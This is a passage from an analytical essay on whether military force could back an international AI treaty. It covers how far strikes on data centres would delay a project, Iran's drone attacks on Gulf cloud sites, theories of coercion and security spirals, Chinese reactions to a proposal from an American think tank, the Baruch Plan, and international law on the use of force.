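| 800 | 36 months | 37.8 months | 1.8 months |

The country loses the 90 units only once, and they matter less as deliveries grow. Better algorithms shorten the delay further, because the country needs fewer of the missing chips. If algorithms also became three times as efficient each year, as MIRI's team assumes, a project 12 months from completion would be delayed by about three months instead of 6.4.

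An attacker has a reason to strike early, especially at the chip supply, because most of the chips the violator needs have not yet been made. But at that stage the attacker has little evidence that the project is dangerous. By the time the evidence is strong, the violator has probably installed most of those chips.

The modeller also doubts that time gained by force would be worth much. The attacked country would probably move its research to protected sites under military control and concentrate on AI that could defeat the attacker. Similarly, Iraq arguably put more effort into nuclear weapons after Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981.

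### If no new chips arrive

The estimate of one to five years assumes that the attacked country keeps building at the planned rate, whatever the cost. The modeller concedes that private investors and insurers might refuse to fund new data centres after an attack, in which case the government would have to pay. The model also assumes that automated research keeps improving algorithms very quickly as superintelligence approaches.

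A treaty might change the first of these assumptions. Koopmanschap and Barten thought that the parties could halt chip production if necessary. Let $r$ be the share of chips that survives an attack, and let algorithms become $a$ times as efficient each year. If no new chips arrive, the delay in years is

$$T = \frac{\ln(1/r)}{\ln a}.$$

With a tenth of the chips left and algorithms improving threefold each year, the delay would be 2.1 years. If the treaty's limits on research slowed that improvement to 1.5-fold a year, the delay would be 5.7 years. The violator could still shorten these delays by pooling its chips. If its leading project had used a quarter of the country's chips and then received nine-tenths of the surviving ones, the delays would fall to 11 months and 2.5 years.

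The formula leaves out that researchers with fewer chips also improve their algorithms more slowly, which would lengthen the delay. It also assumes that the chip supply stays closed. The coalition could ensure this for a country that imports all its chips, but a country with its own chip factories could reopen them after expelling the inspectors, unless it had already dismantled the factories.

Halting supply would also give the coalition more time to respond to a breakout. *Agreements Have a Clock* models two countries that pause their AI projects while their chip stocks keep doubling every six months. At the start of the pause, the country that is behind would need 12 months of secret work to catch up with the leader. Two years later it would need less than six, because it would have many more chips. With the paper's illustrative numbers, an agreement remains worthwhile for both countries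 for only about 19 months, or nearly 32 if monitoring costs half as much. If the treaty also froze the chip stock, the warning time would no longer shrink for this reason.

Destroying a secret site is also a much smaller task than the one in the model, where the attacker tries to slow an entire national industry. A government that hides 50,000 chips while inspectors watch all the others may have nowhere else to continue the training run. A strike could end the project, at least until the government openly broke the agreement and used its declared chips.

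### Iran's attacks on Amazon's data centres

Data centres have already been attacked in war. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026) reports that in the first days of the war Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone landed near a site in Bahrain and damaged it. The Nation Thailand's *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity* says Reuters called the attack in the Emirates the first known case of military action disrupting a data centre run by a major American technology company.

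About 60 Amazon services in the region failed at first, according to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. Banking apps and company software stopped working. The attacks started fires, the authorities cut the power, and the firefighters' water caused more damage, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*.

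Recovery has been slow. In April, damage to a second group of data centres took Amazon's whole Bahrain region offline. In September, Amazon announced that it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of its three zones in the Emirates, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026). It was replacing the damaged equipment in the Emirates but gave no completion date, and it promised an update on Bahrain in early 2027. EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) reported that access had still not returned by late October.

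A few drones put data centres out of use for more than half a year, but most customers had used backups or copies of their data to move their work to other regions before the loss became permanent. A developer with a saved copy of its model and access to other chips could likewise move a training run elsewhere after a strike. The developer would have more trouble finding those chips under a treaty that kept every large cluster under inspection.

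The comparison has limits, because these were ordinary cloud sites. AI data centres tend to be much larger, which makes them easier to hit, and they cost at least $50 billion per gigawatt. Iran was also not trying to stop a training run. Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* describes the attacks as a way to punish American companies and their customers in the region, and to threaten more damage if Iran's demands were not met. According to American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026), Iranian state media said the aim was to investigate whether the sites hosted American military and intelligence work.

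Companies have generally continued work on more than $100 billion of AI projects in the Gulf, despite a sharp rise in insurance costs. An Oracle executive said in October that the company had added "a couple" of data centres in the Emirates and Saudi Arabia over the previous six months, according to The National's *Oracle opening more data centres in UAE and Saudi Arabia* (2026). He was reluctant to reveal all their locations because somebody might attack them. The Emirates are considering spreading out a planned 5-gigawatt campus and putting some of it underground, according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. If countries under a treaty reacted the same way, inspectors would have more sites to find and each would be harder to destroy.

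Iran has also tried to use the attacks to compel others to stop supporting some AI firms. In October the speaker of its parliament warned governments and companies in the region not to provide money, land or energy to firms that he accused of helping attacks on Iran. The attacks had shown that Iran was willing to hit data centres, but construction continued. A believable threat still fails if the target expects to gain more by ignoring it than by complying.

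### Making a threat believable

The economist Thomas Schelling studied how a government can make others believe a threat it would rather not carry out, such as a threat to bomb a nuclear-armed country's data centre. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he argued that a government can gain by giving up its freedom to back down. For example, an army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, so an enemy who sees the bridge burn knows the army will have to fight.

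Schelling's later book, *Arms and Influence* (1966), applied this to the American garrison in West Berlin. A few thousand soldiers could not have stopped a Soviet attack, but their deaths would have made it very hard for the United States to stay out of the war.

A treaty could copy this by having inspectors from many countries live at the largest data centres. A government attempting a breakout would have to expel or arrest them, which would anger all their home countries. But the coalition's bombs would also endanger the inspectors, so the host could detain them as a shield. Bosnian Serb forces took hundreds of UN peacekeepers hostage in May 1995 after NATO air strikes.

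By Schelling's standard, Article XII of MIRI's draft is a weak commitment. It permits each member to attack but does not require any of them to do so. A violator would know that every member could leave the attack to another.

Schelling also described "the threat that leaves something to chance". A government that would never choose a nuclear war may still take steps that could cause one through panic or accident, and its opponent may believe that it will take them. For example, the United States might sabotage a Chinese training run without knowing how China would respond. This makes a threat against a nuclear power more believable, but only because it creates a real danger of both governments losing control.

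In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), James Fearon, who doubts that superintelligence would cancel nuclear deterrence, distinguished two ways leaders can show resolve. They can *tie hands* by ensuring that backing down later would hurt them, usually by making a public promise that voters would punish them for breaking. They can also *sink costs* by spending something up front that can't be recovered whatever happens next, such as the money to move troops.

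Suppose that stopping a forbidden run is worth $v$ to a coalition, that the fighting would cost it $c$, and that breaking its public promise would cost $a$. Once the violation has happened, the coalition attacks if

$$v - c > -a, \quad \text{or} \quad v + a > c.$$

If $v$ is 40 and $c$ is 60, the coalition will not attack without a promise. If it has promised to attack and would lose 30 by breaking its word, it will attack, because 40 plus 30 is more than 60. Money already spent on bombers is not in the formula because it is gone whether or not the coalition attacks. Buying the bombers can still show that $v$ is high, because a coalition that cared little about the violation would not have bought them.

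In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, although this creates a greater risk of war than sinking costs does. A leader whose hands are tied may have to fight if the other side does not yield. In the example, the coalition ends up in a war that does it more harm than the forbidden run would have.

Real promises may bind leaders less. In *The Cost of Empty Threats* (2011), Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard argued that voters usually care more about whether a policy is sensible than about whether the leader kept to an earlier threat. Many voters would probably forgive a government for breaking its promise to bomb a data centre if keeping it meant a serious risk of nuclear war.

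Sinking costs is also difficult here. The United States and China already own bombers and missiles for other reasons, so having these weapons reveals little about what either country would do over a training run. Giving up something valuable for the sake of the treaty would be better evidence. A government would have little reason to stop its own largest training runs unless it took the danger seriously.

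### How often military demands succeed

*Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011) lists 210 cases in which one state demanded something from another and threatened force. The demand succeeded in 87 of them (about 41%). These cases are the closest historical comparison for a demand to admit inspectors. They are weaker evidence about deterring violations, because a deterrent that works usually leaves no incident to count.

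The cases are also a selective sample. Governments that expected to give way may have done so before anyone threatened them, which would make threats look less effective than they are. But governments may also avoid making threats they expect to fail, so the success rate could instead be too high.

Nuclear weapons do not appear to make such demands more successful. In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013), Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann used the same data on compellent threats and found that nuclear-armed states succeeded about 20% of the time and other states about 32%. (Both rates are below 41% because the two studies count successes differently.) They attribute the lack of a nuclear advantage to the severe political damage a state would suffer if it used a nuclear weapon for anything less than survival. They think nuclear weapons are much more useful for defending a country than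 for extracting concessions.

Matthew Kroenig reached a more favourable conclusion for nuclear powers in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013). He studied 52 pairs of opponents in crises between nuclear-armed states and found that the side with more warheads was more likely to get its way. By that reasoning, the larger American arsenal might help the United States against China. But Kroenig included crises in which neither side made the kind of explicit demand that Sechser recorded.

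Neither study covers a threat to bomb a data centre, and both draw on a small number of confrontations between nuclear powers. They give no precise odds for AI enforcement, but they suggest that a coalition should not expect a country to admit inspectors just because the coalition is stronger.

### Weak outsiders and great powers

A threat of force is easiest to believe when the target is a weak country outside the treaty. Such a country might have one large cluster, built entirely from imported hardware. The coalition could destroy the cluster with little fear of retaliation, then refuse to sell replacements. If the threat didn't deter the country, an attack would probably stop it.

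Even so, weak countries sometimes refuse. In *Goliath's Curse* (2010), Sechser argued that a strong state's threats may fail because the target expects more demands to follow. Suppose admitting inspectors would do a country 10 units of harm and an attack would do 30. The country gives way if it expects only one demand. If it expects three more of the same size, giving way would do 40 units of harm, so it prefers to resist. The coalition could reduce this fear by stating in advance exactly what inspectors may ask for.

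A threat against the United States or China is much harder to believe. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a forbidden run has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. A strike has a 50% chance of delaying the run long enough for the two sides to find a solution, so it lowers the risk by five percentage points. Assume for simplicity that a nuclear war would be as bad as the catastrophe.

| Target | Catastrophe risk avoided by striking | Added risk of nuclear war | Net effect on risk |
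|---|---|---|---|
| Weak outsider | 5 points | 0.1 points | 4.9 points lower |
| Nuclear power | 5 points | 10 points | 5 points higher |

A nuclear power can make the same calculation and conclude that nobody will attack. It may be wrong if its rival thinks, as Yudkowsky does, that the training run is far more likely to be fatal. But the rival then has to convince it that this belief is sincere. One American think tank has suggested military strikes on Chinese data centres, according to the OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), though the suggestion doesn't commit any government to act.

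The modeller thinks that an American attack on China would be difficult and a Chinese attack on the United States almost infeasible. China would have to hit more sites, with forces less able to operate far from home. It would also damage its own supply of chips, and an American counterattack could leave it further behind. China's threat would therefore depend on the fear that a small attack could grow into a general war.

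This leaves a coalition with a threat that works best against the countries least likely to build superintelligence first. The threat could still be useful, since a pause by the United States and China would give other countries time to catch up. But the United States and China would have to hold each other to the agreement mainly by other means, such as the risk that if one broke it, the other would resume its own project.

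Data centres that American or Chinese companies run in smaller countries fall between these cases. An attacker could destroy them without bombing the territory of a nuclear power. Iran did this, although it was already at war with the United States. Such attacks would leave most of either country's chips untouched. According to the Modern War Institute analysis, most American and Chinese data centres are likely to be at home, where only "the most aggressive strategic attacks" would reach them.

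## Would rivals read enforcement forces as preparation for attack?

Bombers that can reach a forbidden data centre can also reach a permitted one, along with the air defences and command posts around it. A government that sees them arrive has to guess their purpose, and may mistake an enforcement patrol for the start of a war or a real attack for a patrol.

### Two models of how wars start

Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, set out two models of how threats affect the risk of war in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). In the *deterrence model*, an ambitious state looks for weakness and attacks when it thinks nobody will resist. The standard example is Germany in the 1930s. After Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia in 1938, he doubted that they would fight for Poland. The remedy is visible strength, because an aggressor treats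 each concession as a reason to demand more.

In the *spiral model*, neither state wants a war. Each arms to protect itself, but the other sees the weapons and not the motive. Many historians have described Europe before 1914 in this way. Jervis put much of the blame on leaders who know that their own intentions are peaceful and wrongly assume that the rival knows it too. When the rival then arms out of fear, they take it as evidence of aggression and arm further, so the threats help to cause the war they were meant to prevent.

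Yudkowsky's imagined war over a Russian cluster follows the deterrence model, because Russia goes ahead believing that the allies will back down. The "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" that worries RAND's analysts is closer to the spiral model. The two models imply opposite policies for the same bombers, since a coalition has to look willing to fight to prove its resolve, but unwilling to fight to prove it is harmless.

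Jervis thought each model fits some cases, depending mainly on what the other government wants. Weapons matter too. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), he asked whether attacking is easier than defending, and whether an observer can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. He called a world where attack is easier and the weapons look alike "doubly dangerous", because even a state content with what it has must then prepare to strike first.

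Enforcement forces are hard to tell apart from forces for a war. A state could use the same missile to destroy an illegal training run or to launch a surprise attack. It is less clear whether attack is easier than defence. Data centres are easy to hit, as Iran's drones showed, but a nuclear-armed owner can still retaliate. Unarmed inspectors are much less ambiguous than bombers, although their notes could help someone choose targets.

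### Telling fear from ambition

Suppose a government puts its next 50,000 chips underground after a coalition moves bombers nearby. A supporter of the deterrence model would see a cheat preparing a breakout, while a supporter of the spiral model would see a frightened government protecting its property. If frightened governments would do this 80% of the time and ambitious ones 90%, the move is very weak evidence of motive. An observer who had considered the two motives equally likely would now put the probability of ambition at only 53%.

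Better evidence comes from choices that would require an ambitious government to give up more than a frightened one. For example, the coalition could offer an equal freeze on new chips, with inspections on both sides and no strike forces nearby. Suppose the government is equally likely to be frightened or ambitious, and that frightened governments would accept 60% of the time and ambitious ones 10%. Acceptance would then raise the chance that the government is merely frightened from 50% to 86%. Refusal would lower it only to 31%, because a frightened government might refuse out of distrust.

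Timing can also help distinguish fear from ambition. If the government began hiding chips a year before any bombers arrived, the bombers can't be the reason. The coalition could also pull its forces back for a few months and see how the government responds. If it opens more halls to inspectors, it was probably afraid, and if it removes chips from declared sites, it was probably waiting for a chance to do so. But a site with 100,000 chips might need only seven months for a dangerous training run, so this test could be risky if the government turned out to be ambitious.

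Leaders may also draw the wrong lesson from accurate evidence. If a government admits inspectors while bombers are nearby and diplomats are offering a freeze, people will credit whichever they already trusted more, threats or talks. Some governments are both frightened and ambitious, and pressure would both deter and provoke them.

### The assurance dilemma

The spiral model explains why a peaceful government might fear attack, and more recent research explains why a threat against that government might fail even if it finds the threat credible.

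Suppose the coalition tells a government to admit inspectors or lose its largest data centre. The government has a reason to comply only if it expects to keep the data centre afterwards. Nuno Monteiro argues in *Why US Power Does Not Deter Challenges* that the target must expect punishment "if and only if" it defies the demand. He was trying to explain why American threats had deterred the Soviet Union under Khrushchev, which had nuclear missiles that could reach the United States, but were failing against the much weaker North Korea and Iran. The United States could badly damage either country while suffering little itself. He concluded that these governments doubted the American promise to leave them alone if they complied.

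Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, developed this into a theory. They argue that the credibility of a promise of restraint depends on the state's power and its reputation for restraint. More power makes a state's threats easier to believe and its promises of restraint harder to believe, because a strong state can easily attack whether or not the other government complies. A record of leaving compliant governments alone can offset the doubt about its promises. An enforcement coalition for AI would start with great power and no such record.

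Reid Pauly calls the underlying problem the *assurance dilemma* in *The art of coercion* (2025). In the concluding chapter, *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, he argues that when a state makes its threat more believable or more severe, it undermines its promise not to punish compliance. The target then feels "damned if they do and damned if they don't" and has no reason to comply.

Several measures that would strengthen enforcement against AI violations would also make an unjustified attack easier. Bombers close to a data centre shorten the time any strike would take. A president who tells voters that a rival's AI programme threatens their survival will find it easier to order an attack on that programme, and harder to call one off after the rival admits inspectors. Military planners who receive the inspectors' maps can hit the right building whether or not there has been a violation.

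Compliance may weaken the promise further. A government that gives up its most advanced training runs, or ships its chips abroad, has less to bargain with later. In 2003 Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, agreed to give up his nuclear and chemical weapons programmes, and in 2011 NATO air strikes helped rebels overthrow him. Any government told to disarm can cite that case, whatever the reasons for the intervention.

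The dilemma is not equally strong in every dispute. In the model used in *Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining*, a 2017 article by Andrew Kydd and Roseanne McManus, threats help a state get a better deal in most disputes, while assurances are needed only when war would break out without them. Pauly has also argued that the credibility of threats and the credibility of assurances do not always move in opposite directions. A coalition could, for example, limit inspections to counting chips and announce which findings would end the matter, without reducing its ability to strike. But AI inspection still looks like a case where assurance is needed, because the inspected government has to expose its sites to the states that threaten them.

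### How much fear an agreement can survive

The earlier calculation of when cheating would pay gave compliance a fixed value, $V$. Let $a$ be the chance of attack that a government expects even if it complies, and let $L$ again be its loss from an attack. Compliance is now worth

$$V - aL.$$

Earlier, $V$ was 20 and $L$ was 60. When inspectors caught 90% of violations in time and force followed 90% of those discoveries, evasion was worth −13.4.

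| Feared chance of attack despite compliance ($a$) | Value of complying | Value of evading | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | −13.4 | Comply |
| 0.2 | 8 | −13.4 | Comply |
| 0.4 | −4 | −13.4 | Comply |
| 0.6 | −16 | −13.4 | Evade |

The government changes its mind when $a$ reaches $33.4/60$, or about 0.56. The agreement can therefore survive a feared 50% chance of unprovoked attack, but only if punishment is nearly certain. If the government thinks force would follow only 70% of discoveries, evasion is worth 11.8, and the threat fails once $a$ passes about 0.14.

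With inspectors this good, each ten-point rise in the chance that force follows a discovery offsets a 21-point rise in the fear of unprovoked attack. On these figures, building up forces is therefore worthwhile unless it adds more than twice as much to that fear as to the expected punishment of cheats. It probably wouldn't do so against a weak country that doubted the coalition could reach its data centre. A nuclear power, however, already knows that the coalition has bombers, and is more likely to doubt that anyone would risk a nuclear war by using them. Extra bombers would then do little to make the punishment more believable, and could still make an unprovoked attack look more likely.

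The calculation also contains an assumption about what the forbidden model would do for its owner. A government that evades the agreement and escapes punishment could still suffer an unprovoked attack. Ignoring that possibility makes sense if the finished model would protect the government from attack. Suppose instead that it would give no protection, and that such an attack would be as likely and as damaging as before. Evasion would then be worth

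$$-13.4 - 26.6a,$$

and compliance would be the better choice for any value of $a$ below 1.

So in this example, fear of attack pushes a government towards cheating only if it thinks forbidden AI would make it safer. A leader who agreed with Fearon that nuclear weapons will keep protecting their owners would feel little of this pressure, but one who expected superintelligence to bring military dominance would feel a great deal. Supporters of armed backing want a threat because they believe some leaders expect such dominance.

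### What nearby forces reveal

How much fear the forces cause depends partly on how unusual they are. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 10% chance that the coalition is planning an attack. If an attack is planned, the rival would see strike forces nearby with probability 0.9. If such forces are otherwise rare, it would see them with probability 0.05 when no attack is planned. Once it sees them, its estimate becomes

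$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.05} \approx 0.67.$$

Now suppose that enforcement routinely keeps forces in the area, so the rival would see them with probability 0.6 even if no attack is planned. The same sighting then raises the rival's estimated probability of an attack only to 14%. The stronger agreement in the previous example would easily survive that estimate, while the weaker one would be right at its limit. The estimate in the first case is high enough to break even the stronger agreement.

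Routine patrols do less for a rival that is already suspicious.

| Estimate before seeing the forces | After, if such forces are rare | After, if they are routine |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67% | 14% |
| 40% | 92% | 50% |

The patrols also hide preparations for a real attack. Suppose the rival puts its own forces on alert only when it thinks the chance of an attack is above 50%. If strike forces rarely appear, a rival that starts at 10% would be on alert before nine out of ten real attacks, but if they appear routinely, seeing them would never be enough to put it on alert. Israel made a similar mistake in 1973, when its intelligence analysts took Egypt's preparations for the October attack to be another of its repeated exercises near the Suez Canal.

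A rival that knows this will look for other signs. Suppose the coalition would withdraw its inspectors with probability 0.8 before an attack and 0.1 at other times. If the rival sees a withdrawal as well as the routine forces, its estimate of the chance of attack rises from 14% to 57%. The coalition would then have trouble withdrawing inspectors for an innocent reason, such as a staff strike or a visa dispute, without alarming the rival. If it were planning a surprise attack, it would have a reason to leave them in place.

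The patrols would not be routine at first, either, so the 67% estimate is the better guide to how the rival would react to the first deployment. Even familiar activity can cause alarm if relations are bad. NATO ran its Able Archer command exercise every autumn, but the November 1983 exercise included new procedures for releasing nuclear weapons, while Soviet intelligence was looking for signs of a surprise attack. Soviet commanders put some nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland on alert. Historians still disagree about how close Moscow came to believing that an attack was coming.

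An enforcement coalition could reduce rivals' alarm by announcing the size of its patrols and the dates of its exercises well in advance, and by keeping to them. Any departure from the pattern would then be more informative, which would help a compliant government but also give a cheating one more warning of a strike.

### Simulated crises

Simulations offer some evidence of how people might behave in such a crisis, though none of it directly concerns inspections. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes an exercise, set in 2026, with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. The teams playing the United States and China both believed that reaching AGI first would bring enormous power. Within an hour, the American team had blocked all chip exports to China. The moderator announced that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan,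 where most advanced chips are made.

The American players' move pushed the game towards war even though they used no military force. But the moderator decided the move's effect, so the result shows what an expert found plausible rather than how a Chinese government would react.

Predd and colleagues report that in Two Moonshots, one of RAND's exercises on a simulated AGI breakthrough, players' views on first-mover advantage affected how seriously they considered measures that might help American AI but make a crisis with China less stable. This suggests that officials might knowingly accept the risk of a spiral if they thought losing the race would be worse. Jervis's model, by contrast, stresses leaders who do not realise how threatening they look.

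A closer test would give one team the enforcement forces and secret orders, and ask a second team to judge from what it could see whether an attack was coming. Running the test with and without routine patrols would show whether real people update their estimates roughly as calculated.

### A think-tank report and its Chinese readers

In August and September 2026, an American report gave Chinese commentators a chance to react to the idea of strikes on data centres. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank that often advises the US government on China, published *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) on 27 August. The report assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists and examines how AGI would affect US-China competition. Its main author, Jacob Stokes, worked on national security in the Obama White House.

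The executive summary does not mention strikes. It recommends a simulation to explore when and how Washington might intervene to prevent a Chinese AGI. It also recommends talks with China about AGI, better ways to track its inputs, and preparations to steal or reverse-engineer the technology if China gets it first. According to the summary, building AGI would not automatically make either country dominant, and turning the technology into power might sometimes prove unworkable.

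The body of the report goes further and discusses physical infiltration and cyberattacks, which "might not provoke large-scale retaliation", according to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*. It then lists missile and bomb attacks as the final and most dangerous option. Stokes wanted the government to examine whether such measures were feasible, including strikes before China had AGI. Officials would have to work out which facilities to hit and with what weapons, and weigh the risk of a general war. At an online event on 3 September, he said the Department of Defense, the National Security Agency and others should start assessing what intelligence they would need to justify such actions.

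Global Times, a newspaper owned by the Communist Party's *People's Daily*, responded with a commentary calling talk of attacking civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism". It argued that the ideas might become official policy because Stokes had worked in the White House and a founder of CNAS had later coordinated White House policy on the region. It also warned that the global digital order would collapse if one country could label another's supercomputers, chip plants or power grids a strategic threat. It called the proposal a "preemptive strike", though an attack on a system that did not yet exist would be preventive.

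Hu Xijin, the newspaper's former editor, wrote in *胡锡进：若美军事打击中国数据中心，应反击其本土目标* (2026) that China should treat an American strike on its data centres as a declaration of war. He said China should first attack American bases and data centres in the Asia-Pacific, then use intercontinental missiles with conventional warheads against targets in the United States itself. He also wanted China to have more than 1,000 usable nuclear warheads as soon as possible.

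Hu reasons much as the deterrence model would predict. He thinks Washington might attack if it judged that China would not hit back, and that a firmer stance makes war less likely. American officials who read him could use the same model to argue for more forces of their own. His choice of weapon adds another danger, because American radar operators could not tell whether an incoming missile carried a conventional or a nuclear warhead.

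None of this is a statement by the Chinese government. Hu wrote that he was speaking as a private citizen, and that officials in both countries avoid discussing such confrontations in public. *Global Times* is state media, but it is known for a more nationalist tone than Chinese diplomats use, and its commentary does not show what leaders in Beijing concluded. 华侨网's *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), an article on a Chinese-language news site, was calmer in one respect. It acknowledged that a think-tank report is not a decision by the American government, though it said that the public discussion of strikes would itself poison the atmosphere. It also quoted William Hartung, an American arms analyst, who said it would be extremely reckless to strike Chinese data centres because of how China might use them in future.

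The episode is weak evidence about inspections backed by force, because CNAS did not propose inspections. Under MIRI's treaty, both countries would stop training above the same limit, and a Chinese data centre that passed inspection would in principle be safe from attack. CNAS wants the United States to continue its AI work while considering how to stop China's. Under that policy, China could avoid an attack only by giving up AGI while the United States pursued it, and would get almost no assurance in return. Chinese commentators might react less angrily to limits that bound both sides.

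Still, they treated a proposal for planning as evidence of intent, and the author's past job as a clue to future policy. Article XII would be much stronger evidence, because it would be law, and military staffs would have to prepare target lists. The coalition could call these lists contingency plans, but Beijing could not easily verify this.

### Chinese views on limits

The Chinese government accepts in official documents that AI is dangerous enough to need rules. In October 2023, it announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, which supports testing AI systems according to their level of risk. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. China released a plan for global AI governance in July 2025 and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai.

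The 2023 initiative also calls for respect for national sovereignty, and opposes exclusive groups and "unilateral coercive measures" that obstruct other countries' AI development. This language was presumably aimed at American chip controls, but armed enforcement by a coalition would be a far more serious example of what the initiative opposes. 华侨网 similarly summarises China's position as holding that AI should serve people, humans should control its military uses, and governments should not turn technology into a weapon or a contest between blocs.

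Some Chinese scientists have supported much tighter limits. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, a group that included the computer scientist Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University and the Canadian researcher Yoshua Bengio agreed on red lines, including that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. Such self-improvement is close to the intelligence recursion that Hendrycks and his co-authors want to prevent. The group also called for governments to register training runs above certain thresholds, a first step towards the registers inspectors would need.

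The scientists asked each government to register training runs at home, and did not propose that foreign states bomb violators. Their influence on Chinese policy is uncertain. CNAS describes China's approach to AGI as a "messy" mixture of aims, with AGI a rising government priority but less central to Chinese AI work than it is in Silicon Valley. Such a government might give up the largest training runs more easily than an American one could. It would have less reason to do so if the offer came with a threat of bombing, because Chinese officials who opposed the agreement could then present the limits as surrender.

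## Who would decide that a violation justifies force?

A government threatened with military enforcement will want to know who decides when to attack and whether it can trust them. The great powers first argued about this in 1946, in response to the danger of the atomic bomb.

### The Baruch Plan

On 14 June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented the United States' plan to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission. An international authority would own or manage all atomic work that could lead to a bomb, and would license and inspect the rest. Only the authority could lawfully do the dangerous work, so inspectors who found a plant run by a country doing it would not have to prove what the plant was for. Under MIRI's limit of 16 H100-equivalents outside declared sites, inspectors who found more than that at an undeclared site would similarly not have to prove what the chips were for.

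Baruch wanted the treaty to set penalties in advance for violations such as seizing one of the authority's plants or obstructing its staff. In his speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment". Any of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could ordinarily veto such punishment, but Baruch wanted to remove the veto for atomic violations.

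Baruch's plan built on the Acheson-Lilienthal report, which had left out punishment. According to *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, the report's drafters expected that a government that seized a plant would need about a year to make a threatening number of bombs. One of them imagined the ruler of "Ruritania" sending soldiers to expel a plant's international staff. The other countries would then go to war, and their aircraft would bomb the plant first. The drafters saw the organisation of such a war as a political question outside their task. They unanimously opposed Baruch's penalties, though David Lilienthal conceded that their own plan was only a warning device. Baruch feared that the warning might come as little as three months ahead, leaving little time for debate.

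The United States had itself supported the veto a year earlier. As Wu recounts, American officials would not let other countries order U.S. forces into an unknown future war.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered Baruch five days later with a plan to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months. Each country would punish violations under its own law, and the Security Council veto would remain. In July he said that weakening the veto would be "wrong, and perhaps fatal". The Soviet Union was usually outvoted in the UN, so without a veto it would have had to trust a majority friendly to Washington.

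The order of the steps also favoured the Americans. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, point out that the Soviet Union would first have had to reveal its resources to a survey, while the United States kept its bombs. The Americans could then have abandoned the plan with little loss, which amounted to a hidden veto of their own.

At the end of December, ten members of the commission voted for the Baruch Plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then prevented its adoption, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*.

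A compromise on the veto might have kept the talks going. In 1947 the Soviet Union suggested that the inspection body could decide some matters by majority vote, and Wu thinks the Americans may have missed a chance to find out which ones. But a compromise probably would not have saved the plan. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and the Wilson Center article quotes Gromyko's later judgment that Stalin would never have given the bomb up. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined". They also think the veto probably had no strategic value, because the only real penalty for a great power that broke the treaty was war, and a veto could not stop other countries from starting one.

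### What the law allows

Baruch's delegation had another way around the veto. Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and an American memorandum suggested that the atomic treaty might define "armed attack" broadly enough to include some preparations for an attack. Article XII of MIRI's draft similarly relies on self-defence to justify attacks on AI projects.

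Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to use or threaten force against each other. In the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*, the lawyers Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen list three exceptions: consent of the state concerned, Security Council authorisation, and self-defence against an actual or imminent armed attack.

The ban on threats of force applies from the day a coalition announces that it will back inspections with force. In a 1996 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice held that a stated readiness to use force is unlawful if the use itself would be. A coalition therefore can't wait until it finds a violation to consider whether force would be lawful.

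Lawyers disagree about how early self-defence may begin. Some read Article 51 literally and would make a state wait until an attack has started. Others accept action against an imminent attack, usually citing the *Caroline*, a ship that British forces destroyed in American waters in 1837 because it was supplying Canadian rebels. The US secretary of state, Daniel Webster, replied that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming", with no time for deliberation. A few lawyers would also allow force against grave threats that are not yet imminent, a position that Grimal and Pollard (2022) defend in *Embodied Artificial Intelligence and Jus ad Bellum Necessity* and admit is provocative. In 2004, a UN panel advised governments to bring such threats to the Security Council instead.

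A training run with months to go would fail Webster's test. Corn and Jensen think China's AI development is extremely unlikely to amount to an imminent armed attack on the United States. They were writing about ordinary competition, and a run that might produce a superintelligence would be a stronger case for self-defense. But the main danger MIRI describes is that the builders lose control of their system, which would be an accident rather than an armed attack, even if it killed many people.

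The doctrine of necessity in international law can also excuse an otherwise unlawful act that averts a grave and imminent peril. In 1967 Britain bombed the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian tanker wrecked outside British territorial waters, to burn the leaking oil, and no government objected. But necessity does not excuse aggression, and bombing another country's data centre is much harder to justify than bombing an abandoned ship.

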